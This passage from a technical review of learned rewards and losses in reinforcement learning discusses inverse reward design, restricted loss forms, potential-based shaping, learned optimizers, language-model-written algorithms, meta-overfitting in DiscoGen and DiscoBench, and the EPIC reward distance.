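Disco103's lead in return with its own partner is uncertain, since one statistical test found it significant and another narrowly did not (p = 0.053). Its lead with unfamiliar partners is clearer. But return is a proxy here too, and MAPPO is better at getting both agents to their goals. Luo and Li think Disco103's agents settled for positions that kept their distances small without both reaching their goals.

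Training with a partner that learned in a separate copy of the environment raised Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%. But in a flocking task, where one agent shelters the other from the wind, separate learning made Disco103's results much worse. When the partner learned alongside it, Disco103's results hardly changed as Luo and Li strengthened the sheltering effect, but stayed below MAPPO's at every strength.

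The results in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, seem to favour Disco103. MAPPO scored far higher with the partner it had trained with, but Disco103 scored over three times as high as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's agents and their new partners blocked each other on 28% of time steps, compared with 13% for Disco103. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's teams develop rigid habits that fail with other partners.

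Two of the ten unfamiliar partners followed a script that cooks and delivers soup competently, and the other eight had learned from experience or demonstrations. From the averages that Luo and Li report, readers can calculate the results for the eight learned partners and for agents before training.

| Average return in Overcooked | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| With its own partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
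| With all ten unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| With the two scripted partners | 47.2 | 11.5 |
| With the eight learned partners | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| With all ten, before the agent's training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| With the two scripted partners, before the agent's training | 64.0 | 63.5 |

Disco103's entire lead comes from the two scripted partners. Training made both kinds of agent worse with unfamiliar partners than they had been at the start. A scripted cook can deliver soup alone, so the score depends largely on whether the other agent stays out of the way, and an untrained agent does that best. Disco103 may have kept more of its score because it had learned less, since it earned little even with its own partner. The experiment shows that MAPPO's training harmed this kind of cooperation more than Disco103's did, but it gives little evidence that Disco103 learned to work with unfamiliar partners.

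### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent interpret its reward with caution, whereas most remedies try to improve the reward before anyone uses it. The agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind. If the agent later meets something that environment did not contain, it should not assume that the reward scores it correctly.

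In their model, an agent's behaviour $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and its total reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ but writes down a proxy $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces there. The model assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

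$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $w$ is the true objective:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v\right)dv$$

$P(w)$ is the prior probability, and $\phi_v$ denotes the average features that would result from some other proxy $v$. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ corrects for objectives that almost any proxy would satisfy, because the choice of one proxy is weak evidence for them. It takes a lot of computation, since every alternative proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate it from a sample of proxies, or replace it with a calculation that treats the proxy's behaviour as expert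 demonstrations.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has grass and dirt but no lava, and the designer forgets that lava exists. No proxy can lead the robot into lava on that map, so the weight on lava affects neither the numerator of the likelihood nor its normalizer $\tilde{Z}(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava's weight equals its prior. The agent therefore treats the proxy as uninformative about lava, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

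The agent also has to plan cautiously, because maximizing the average reward over the posterior would ignore the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw several sets of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10. A direct path takes four steps and crosses two lava squares, while a detour takes ten steps on dirt. With the average lava weight of 0, the direct path is better because it totals −4 and the detour totals −10. With the worst-case weight of −10, the direct path totals −24, so the cautious agent takes the detour.

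The worst case depends on where zero is set for each feature, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. In preliminary tests, setting zero at the average behaviour in training worked best.

In experiments on small maps, the robot entered lava much less often with this method than when it followed the proxy literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target and the proxy scored the labels. In that case, the behaviour used for the inference came from planning on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of the measurements. The method had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious agent avoids good surprises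 as well as bad ones.

The method is harder to apply to a reward that no human wrote. A person chooses the outer score and the simulator, and the search then finds a reward that scores well. The person's intent affects the reward only through those two choices, so an agent that already knows them learns nothing more about the intent from the winning reward. The natural correction is to treat the outer score as the proxy and consider what else its author might have meant by it. A winning reward is direct evidence of intent only if someone has watched the resulting behaviour and approved it, as in the humanoid experiment with Eureka.

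The method also does not protect against errors that the search exploited during training, because it assumes that behaviour in the training environment was close to what the designer wanted. If a simulated robot drags its hip because dragging scores well under the simulator's physics, the dragging counts as evidence of what the designer wants. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are simple and unsystematic, whereas a search picks out whichever errors raise the score most.

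Searched rewards are also hard to interpret because they compensate for the limits of a particular learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a fallible designer, whereas Singh and colleagues study a limited agent, and a reward search involves both. Someone who read the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty as evidence of the designer's values would wrongly conclude that the designer cared about thirst. To avoid this error, the inference would have to use the actual learner's behaviour under each reward, which requires a full training run for every alternative in $\tilde{Z}(w)$. A search has already trained dozens or hundreds of policies, and its records could supply some of those alternatives, but the rewards it tried are mostly revisions of earlier winners and would not represent the full range of possible rewards.

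## Restricting the form of the learned reward or loss

Another remedy is to limit which rewards or losses the search may choose from. This acts earlier than inverse reward design, which makes an agent cautious about a reward that someone has already chosen. Less expressive functions have fewer ways to exploit the quirks of one task, learner or simulator. The restriction usually lowers the outer score, because some of the excluded functions would have scored higher.

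With 1,000 training tasks, shortening the candidate programs from 1,000 bits to 100 lowers the sampling bound from 0.59 to 0.19. The bound does not cover new kinds of task, but a restriction can still help there if it withholds an input that changes, such as the agent's observations, from the learned reward or loss.

### A loss without observations

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) presents MetaGenRL, which learns such a loss for agents that control simulated robots. The loss is a small recurrent network that reads an episode backwards, as Learned Policy Gradient does. At each time step the network receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and two value estimates. It averages over the components of the action, so the same loss works for robots with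 different numbers of joints. The loss has about 15,000 parameters, and the networks it trains have 384,000.

The outer loop judges each update with a critic $Q(s,a)$, a network that estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. If $\theta$ are the parameters of the loss and $\phi$ those of the policy, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q\left(s, \pi_{\phi'}(s)\right), \qquad \phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\theta$$

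The loss changes so that one update leads the policy to actions the critic rates more highly. Twenty agents shared one loss during the search and used 12 million steps in total.

The main comparison was with RL², where a single recurrent network is both the policy and the learning rule and can store anything about its training tasks. The table shows average returns after a search on HalfCheetah and LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The search did not include Hopper, a one-legged robot. Evolved Policy Gradients is another learned loss, and the last two rows show hand-designed algorithms.

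| Method | HalfCheetah (in search) | LunarLander (in search) | Hopper (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,552 | 258 | 2,363 |
| RL² | 2,218 | 283 | 5 |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | −701 | −707 | 8 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 187 | 1,894 |
| DDPG | 8,315 | 288 | 2,718 |

RL² learned the training tasks well but failed completely on Hopper. After a search on HalfCheetah and Hopper, it scored 5,180 on HalfCheetah, more than twice MetaGenRL's 2,185, but −479 on LunarLander. It had over eight times as much experience as MetaGenRL, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. Like MetaGenRL, Evolved Policy Gradients keeps the loss separate from the policy, yet it failed even on its training tasks after up to a billion steps, so restricting the form is of little use if the search cannot find a good function within it.

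MetaGenRL's learned losses transferred well from LunarLander to HalfCheetah but poorly from other environments to LunarLander. A loss trained only on LunarLander scored 4,366 on HalfCheetah, better than the loss trained on both environments. Losses trained without LunarLander averaged between −148 and 18 on LunarLander, well below PPO.

The restriction hurts performance on HalfCheetah, where DDPG scored far higher than MetaGenRL. DDPG improves a policy by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. MetaGenRL's loss receives the value estimates only as fixed numbers, so it cannot express DDPG. When Kirsch and colleagues also removed the value estimates, new agents made no meaningful progress. Adding more training environments did not help either, perhaps because a loss without observations cannot distinguish between environments.

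Even with the observations hidden, the loss can still adapt to how skilled its agents are, because rewards and value estimates reveal their skill. On LunarLander, the agents in the search soon mastered the task, and further meta-training then made the loss worse at training new agents. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that the loss "forgets" the early stages of learning when it is trained only on competent agents. McKinney and colleagues offered a similar explanation for rewards that failed to retrain agents from scratch.

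### Treating every action alike

A learning rule can also overfit by preferring a particular action. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. If the first machine pays much more in every training task, a network like RL² learns to choose it from the start, whatever rewards it sees. This is the best strategy in training, but it fails when the second machine pays more. An ordinary policy gradient treats the machines alike, so it has to learn from the rewards which one is better.

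The paper identifies three symmetries that make this kind of overfitting harder. The same rule updates every weight, the rule works for networks of any size, and reordering a network's inputs or outputs only reorders the updates. For a loss $L$ with outputs $y$, the last condition is

$$\nabla L(Py) = P\,\nabla L(y)$$

where $P$ is any reordering and the environment's actions are reordered in the same way. Swapping the two machines then swaps the two updates and changes nothing else. MetaGenRL satisfies this condition by processing all action components identically. Learned Policy Gradient satisfies it because it never receives the action's label.

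Kirsch and colleagues then built the symmetries into a recurrent learner. They replaced each weight of an ordinary network with a small recurrent network, using the same parameters for all of them. On bandit problems, simple control tasks and grid worlds, this learner generalized better than an RL²-style network to reordered observations and actions, different numbers of actions, and new tasks.

The symmetries rule out only preferences that depend on how the inputs and actions are labelled. A symmetric loss can still rely on rewards arriving quickly or on episodes having a fixed length. Learned Policy Gradient's results on Atari depended heavily on its training tasks. Symmetry is also a disadvantage when the labels carry information. If the first machine is always better, a symmetric learner has to rediscover this in every lifetime.

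### Losses with guaranteed improvement

A stronger restriction allows only losses that provably improve the policy. Mirror learning is a theoretical framework that defines a large family of such algorithms, including PPO. Each update replaces the current policy $\pi_k$ with

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathfrak{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)\right]$$

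where $A_{\pi_k}$ is the advantage under the current policy, and the new policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The drift function $\mathfrak{D}$ penalizes change. It must satisfy three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero when $\pi = \pi_k$.
- Its gradient with respect to $\pi$ is zero at $\pi = \pi_k$.

In a single state, keeping the old policy gives a total of zero, because the policy's average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The best new policy therefore has a total of at least zero. Since the drift is never negative, the new policy's average advantage is also at least zero, so it is no worse than the old one. The third condition, that the drift is flat around the old policy, keeps learning from stopping too soon, because a small enough step towards better actions gains more in advantage than it loses in drift. With exact updates, the return never falls and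 converges to the best possible value.

PPO's drift function depends on the ratio $\rho = \pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$, which measures how much more likely an action has become. For each action it is

$$\max\left(0,\; \left[\rho - \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\right] A\right)$$

where clip limits $\rho$ to the given range and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Take an action with an advantage of 2. At $\rho = 1.5$ the gain is 3 and the drift is 0.6, a net 2.4. At $\rho = 1.2$ the gain is already 2.4 with no drift, so the policy gains nothing by going further.

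Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched over drift functions in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* and called the result Learned Policy Optimisation. They represented the drift function with a neural network whose structure enforces the three conditions. The network's eight inputs are combinations of $1-\rho$, $\log\rho$ and $A$, and all eight are zero when $\rho = 1$. Because the network has no constant terms, its output is also zero at that point. A last step subtracts $10^{-6}$ and replaces negative results with zero, so the final output is never negative and is exactly flat around $\rho = 1$.

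The main version also added PPO's drift to the output before that last step. If PPO's drift were already optimal, the network could leave it alone by learning to output zero. Lu and colleagues found that this starting point improved both performance and generalization. They left out inputs such as the learner's settings and task information, because these vary too much in size and scale between environments. (Jackson and colleagues later added the fraction of training completed.)

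The evolutionary search scored each drift function by the return at the end of training. A function learned on a single simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, beat PPO in most environments of the Brax physics simulator. Lu and colleagues then studied the learned network's behaviour and wrote its main features as a short formula, which also beat PPO and worked in environments not used in the search.

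The policy is guaranteed to reach the best return only in the limit, and it may improve very slowly. For example, the function $10^6(\rho-1)^2$ satisfies all three conditions, but each update would make an action with an advantage of 1 only 0.00005% more likely. A search scores the policy after a fixed number of updates, so it selects among valid functions by their speed on the training tasks, and a function that is fast there may be slow elsewhere. Real implementations also estimate the advantage from samples and replace the exact maximum with a few gradient steps, so steady improvement is no longer guaranteed either.

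### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards have a comparable guarantee. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping, which adds to an existing reward the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state, as long as it is zero where an episode ends. Over a lifetime of moves, the added rewards total

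$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because the term $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ from one step cancels the matching term from the next. Only the starting state is left, and its potential does not depend on the policy. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount. This is true of any starting state, so the best action in each state remains the best.

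A search could therefore keep the designer's reward fixed and learn only $\Phi$. This would have prevented the failure of the sliding robot, whose reward included a bonus of 2 for every step with all four feet on the ground. If that position had a potential of 2 instead, the robot would gain about 2 when it put all its feet down and lose about 2 when it lifted one. Walking at 2 metres per second would then score higher than sliding at 0.5 in the corrected simulator, though sliding would still score higher in the faulty one, because it is faster there and the designer's reward is for speed.

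Potential-based shaping also excludes some rewards that suit a limited learner. In Sorg's grid world, for example, the best reward for 25,000 steps reversed the designer's preference for fish over worms, which no shaping potential can do at the optimum.

Shaping can still help or harm a learner that never reaches the optimum. In the earlier corridor example, with food five steps from the start, suppose the potential rises by 0.1 with each step towards the food and there is no discounting. An agent that plans three steps ahead gains 0.1 for each step forward, so it keeps moving until it sees the food and eats it. An agent that plans ten steps ahead also does best by moving forward at every step, whereas under the earlier bonus of 0.3 per step it waited at the marker forever.

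Reversing the sign makes the potential fall by 0.1 per step. The ten-step planner still eats every five steps because the food outweighs the penalty. The three-step planner stays at the start because only the penalty for moving is within its horizon. Both potentials have the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't prevent a search from choosing a potential that suits only the learner used in that search.

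The guarantee also requires the shaping term and the learner to use the same discount factor. If the shaping term uses $\gamma$ but the learner uses $\gamma'$, the terms no longer cancel, and each move into state $s'$ earns an extra $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma' = 0.8$ and a potential of 2, this is a permanent bonus of 0.38 per step.

### An optimizer with many inputs

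OPEN instead gives its learned function as much useful information as possible. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) kept PPO's loss and replaced the optimizer, the rule that turns the loss gradient into a change in each weight, with a learned one. Adam is the most widely used hand-designed optimizer.

OPEN receives each weight, its gradient and running averages of past gradients over six timescales. It also receives the fraction of training completed, the fraction of the current batch's updates completed, the depth of the weight's layer, and a dormancy score. A score near zero means a neuron has become almost inactive, a common problem in reinforcement learning. OPEN can also add random noise to the policy's weights, which helps exploration and can revive inactive neurons.

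Goldie and colleagues trained 17 optimizers for each version of OPEN on a shortened Breakout. Removing any of the four extra inputs lowered the return, and removing dormancy lowered it the most.

OPEN was also trained on a broad range of random grid worlds, always with the same size of agent network. It beat Adam every time on six kinds of grid world outside that range, and with larger and smaller agents. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with entirely different dynamics, it did much better than Adam with settings tuned on the same grid worlds, and slightly worse than Adam tuned on the game itself.

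So a function with many inputs can transfer, though this evidence comes from one meta-training run. The choice of inputs may be part of the reason. Layer depth and the two measures of progress are fractions, and dormancy averages 1 in every layer, so the scale of these inputs does not depend on the task.

### Networks, copies, formulas and code

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares functions of different complexity directly. For each learned component, the study began with a neural network that evolution or meta-gradients had trained. It then made several simpler alternatives:

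- a copy with the same architecture, fitted to the original's outputs on artificial inputs
- a copy with layers half as wide
- a symbolic formula fitted to the same outputs
- code from a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in a search similar to the one that found DiscoPOP.

Copying needs no further experience in the environment, and imperfect copying may remove some of the original's quirks. The language model started from a hand-designed algorithm and revised it according to the training scores. The study kept the model's proposal that scored best on the training environments.

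Most of the searches used either Ant alone or four MinAtar games. The tests covered those environments, three other robots, CartPole and Craftax-Classic, with 16 runs in each. The exception was Learned Policy Gradient, which used grid worlds for the search and MinAtar for the tests. In the table, "elsewhere" means environments outside the search, and the simple optimizer is a version of OPEN without the extra inputs.

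| Learned component | Language-model code | Same-size copy | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift function | Worst in training, best elsewhere | Small gain elsewhere | Similar to the copies |
| Simple optimizer | Best in training and elsewhere | As weak as the original on Ant | Poor |
| OPEN without memory | Failed | Small gain elsewhere after MinAtar | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Better than the original elsewhere | Poor | Not tested |
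| Learned Policy Gradient | Not tested | Higher average elsewhere, but uncertain | Not tested |

The drift function is the clearest case of a simpler function that scored worse in the search but better outside it. The study attributes this to how close the language model's proposals stayed to PPO, which people designed for a wide range of tasks.

The published code shows that the resemblance is only partial. The most important property of a drift function is the ratio $\rho$ at which it stops the policy from changing an action's probability further. The table gives this ratio for $\epsilon = 0.2$, calculated from the code.

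| Drift function | Action better than average | Action worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Proposal from the search on Ant | No limit | 0.6 |
| Proposal from the search on MinAtar | 1.2 | No limit |

Each proposal drops one of PPO's two limits, although taking few gradient steps per update still keeps the policy from changing too far. Both proposals satisfy the three conditions of mirror learning, as does the neural network that performed better than them in training but worse elsewhere. Mirror learning's guarantee therefore did not make the functions transfer equally well.

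Copies of the same size modestly improved the drift function and the version of OPEN without memory, at least after training on MinAtar, and rarely did harm. Half-width copies were riskier because they sometimes lost too much of the original. Copying failed for OPEN with memory, which runs for the whole of an agent's training, possibly tens of thousands of updates, while the copies were trained on sequences of at most 100.

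Formulas did not generalize better than networks, although earlier work on symbolic optimizers had suggested they would. With few inputs, they were about as good as the other copies. With OPEN's 20 or so inputs, the formula search settled on almost constant expressions. The formula it found on Ant is short and readable, but an agent cannot learn with it because it ignores the gradient and changes every weight by nearly the same small amount at each step, plus some noise.

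A formula fitted to a learned function can also lose that function's guarantee. The printed formula for the MinAtar drift function has a nonzero slope at $\rho = 1$ and can be negative, so it violates two of the three conditions for the guarantee unless other code corrects its output.

The language model also had trouble with many inputs. Many of its proposals for OPEN produced errors even though the prompt described each input. One proposal that ran without errors divides each update by the neuron's dormancy score plus $10^{-7}$, which multiplies the update by ten million when the neuron is inactive and its score is zero. The successful proposal for OPEN with memory was nearly Adam and used the extra inputs only to set a different learning rate for each layer. Later attempts to use more of these inputs made it much worse.

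The optimizer results also favour the language model's code because the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each test environment. For the simple optimizer, the tuned rates ranged from 0.00025 in CartPole to 1.17 in Space Invaders, a factor of more than 4,000. This tuning gave the code information about environments that the search had never used. The drift-function comparison is fairer because the neural versions also had tuned learning rates and $\epsilon$ was 0.2 everywhere.

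OPEN's two sets of results are consistent if breadth of training matters more than the number of inputs. After training on only four MinAtar games, OPEN with memory overfitted and performed worse than an optimizer close to a tuned Adam. After training on many grid worlds, it nearly matched a tuned Adam in a new game without any tuning of its own. The study trained each component only once per setting, so some of its rankings could change if the search were repeated.

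### Losses written as programs

Two searches from 2026 let language models write much more of the learning algorithm. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, evolved whole update rules as code. They also barred the language model from using standard components of reinforcement learning, such as value estimates that build on later estimates, but they did so to encourage novelty.

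The search scored each rule on five environments, with five training runs in each. The two best rules both learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead in it. CG-FPD trains the policy to imitate those plans, while DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by differentiating through the model. The table shows their average returns in five environments that the evolutionary search had not used. SAC is a standard algorithm for continuous control. Higher returns are better, so a negative return is better the closer it is to zero.

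| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

Both rules were far ahead on Swimmer and far behind on Walker2d, so they generalize to some extent but are not reliable replacements for PPO or SAC. These environments were not fully held out, because after the evolutionary search Sygkounas and colleagues tuned each rule's numerical settings and reported the best result for each environment, including the new ones. Every score also comes from the best point in a training run. The evolved rules' performance often fell from its peak before training ended, so the final policy could perform much worse than the reported score.

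Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, kept a working algorithm and let a language model rewrite five functions inside it. These functions process observations, set the targets for value estimates, compute the critic and policy losses, and add exploration bonuses. The search improved average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN.

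Those figures measure success on the task used for each search and depend on a weak starting point. When Li and colleagues started from strong public versions of SAC on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

To test for overfitting, Li and colleagues used each of four evolved SAC programs to train new agents on eight other tasks. The table shows the change in score relative to their original SAC, on a scale where most results lie between 0 and 1.

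| Task used in the search | Other tasks improved | Average change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 | −0.082 |
| Walker, walking | 7 of 8 | +0.097 | −0.207 |
| Quadruped, walking | 6 of 8 | +0.083 | −0.076 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 | −0.669 |

Three programs therefore contain improvements that carry over to other robots, though the baseline was again weak. On HalfCheetah, the best transferred program reached 0.49, while the public version of SAC scored 0.73 without any search.

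The Walker2d program badly overfitted. A later search replaced it with a better one, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the new program transfers. They blame the failure on code that changes behaviour after a fixed number of steps, and recommend using the fraction of training completed instead. This is sensible advice for runs of different lengths, but fixed step counts cannot explain these results because every run lasted one million steps, so a switch at step 300,000 is the same as a switch at 30% of training. More likely, the timing suited how quickly agents learn Walker2d, and a schedule based on fractions could have had the same fault.

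Li and colleagues also note that separate searches kept finding the same changes. Of the 17 best SAC programs, 16 replaced the critic's squared-error loss with one that gives less weight to large errors, as did all five PPO programs. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model wrote all the candidates and such losses were already well known. The transfer tests are better evidence, because if a change recurred only because the language model tended to produce it, there would be no reason to expect it to help on other tasks.

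## Testing a learned reward or loss

A search selects a reward or loss for its high score on the search tasks, so that score is weak evidence that the reward or loss works. A fair test needs conditions that did not influence the selection.

In their 2026 work on algorithm discovery, Goldie and colleagues argue that many benchmarks for language-model agents that design learning algorithms are flawed because they test the trained model on unseen examples from a dataset the agent used to develop its algorithm. Such a test shows whether the model generalizes but not whether the algorithm does.

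A held-out set stays useful only while nobody acts on its results. Suppose a team runs 20 versions of a search, and each version's winner has a true success rate of 70%. If the team tests every winner on 100 held-out episodes and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 79%, because the team has used the held-out set for another round of selection.

One safeguard is to withhold test results until the search is over. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents, uses separate development and test problems. During the search, an agent can submit versions of its work and learn which development problems each one solved. The benchmark adds the program that scores the test problems to the agent's workspace only after the time budget runs out.

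### DiscoGen and DiscoBench

DiscoGen, a task generator built by Goldie and colleagues, also hides its test tasks. In each task, a language-model agent writes part of a learning algorithm. The inner loop uses the current algorithm to train one model on one dataset. In the outer loop, the agent revises the algorithm based on how well it did on the meta-training datasets. DiscoGen then uses the final algorithm to train new models on the meta-test datasets. A third loop can use the meta-test scores to improve the agent.

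In one DiscoGen example, the agent must write the loss and the network for a reinforcement learning algorithm. It can run experiments on Ant, a simulated robot, and Freeway, a video game. The meta-test uses Pusher, another robot task, and Craftax, a survival game. DiscoGen creates the code for the meta-test tasks only after the agent stops, so the agent cannot find details about them in its files. DiscoGen also overwrites any changes the agent made to other parts of the program.

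DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks in 14 areas of machine learning, but they are less varied than this number suggests. About 98% of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning and are different combinations of the same 17 environments and six program modules.

DiscoBench is a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. For each area it has one task per module, plus one in which the agent writes every module. Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models from 2025, with three attempts per task. The baseline was the complete standard code.

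The results are Elo ratings, which summarize wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Valid solutions | Meta-training Elo | Meta-test Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | – | 1129 [1109, 1150] | 1144 [1120, 1166] |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 [1013, 1049] | 998 [974, 1016] |
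| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 [928, 969] | 928 [909, 951] |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 [871, 914] | 931 [911, 955] |

Goldie and colleagues see signs of meta-overfitting in the baseline's relative gain: it rose from 1129 to 1144, while the best agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 1031 to 998. But the baseline's two intervals overlap almost completely, and if the estimates are independent, its 15-point gain has a margin of error of about 31. DeepSeek's 33-point loss has a margin of about 28, so it is probably real, but so is GPT-OSS's 39-point gain, which has a margin of about 31. The ratings in each column also average 1,000, so when one system gains, others must lose, and we cannot tell from the ratings whether any algorithm did worse in absolute terms.

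Two further details complicate the comparison. Goldie and colleagues reserved the slowest datasets for the meta-test, so the meta-test tasks may differ in training length as well as content. The ratings also favour the agent with more valid solutions in pairwise comparisons, so they measure reliability as well as quality.

The failed solutions provide more direct evidence. Many had syntax errors, but others hard-coded details of the meta-training datasets, such as array sizes, and could not run on other datasets. Writing more of the algorithm also made failure more likely. DeepSeek produced valid solutions in 71.3% of attempts when it wrote one module and in 40.5% when it wrote all of them.

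### Tuning an agent on more tasks

In a second experiment, Goldie and colleagues used the third loop to improve the DeepSeek agent's prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the prompt 30 times to try to raise meta-test performance. In one version, all 30 rewrites used the same task. Other versions used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks.

The researchers had used meta-test scores to tune the prompt, so they needed a different test for it. They tested the four prompts on DiscoBench, including areas of machine learning that they had left out of the tuning.

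| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar areas, meta-training | Familiar areas, meta-test | Held-out areas, meta-training | Held-out areas, meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The meta-test rating rose with every increase in the number of tasks, from 965 to 1067 in familiar areas and from 983 to 1024 in held-out ones. The meta-training ratings show no such pattern. Choosing a prompt by its meta-training rating in familiar areas would have meant picking the one tuned on five tasks, whose meta-test rating was 89 points below the best.

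In familiar areas, the prompt tuned on 30 tasks is clearly ahead, but the intervals for the other three overlap. In held-out areas, even the intervals for the prompts tuned on 1 and 30 tasks overlap (954 to 1011 and 995 to 1052). The steady rise makes a real effect more likely, since four equally good prompts would fall in this order by chance only 1 time in 24. The held-out areas are not a fully independent confirmation, because they use the same four prompts.

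### Comparing rewards without a learner

Testing a reward by training an agent takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may be due to the learning algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

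Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between two reward functions directly. It begins by removing any potential-based shaping, which does not affect the best policy:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for a random action and a random next state from $s$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

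$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

For example, an agent in an environment with two states, outside and home, can stay or move at each step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the sample contains all four transitions equally often. The "stay" reward gives 1 for every step that ends at home. The "shaped" reward adds a potential of 2 for being at home. The "arrive" reward gives 1 only for moving from outside to home.

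| Move | Stay | Shaped | Arrive | Stay or shaped, adjusted | Arrive, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside to outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Outside to home | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Home to outside | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Home to home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The stay and shaped rewards become identical after the adjustment, so their distance is 0. Under both, the best policy is to stay at home. The distance from stay to arrive is 0.53, and under the arrive reward the best policy is to leave and come back repeatedly. Without the adjustment, the two distances would be 0.38 and 0.46, and it would be harder to see that only the arrive reward changes the best policy.

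Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on the return, measured by reward $R_A$, that an agent loses by following the best policy for $R_B$:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

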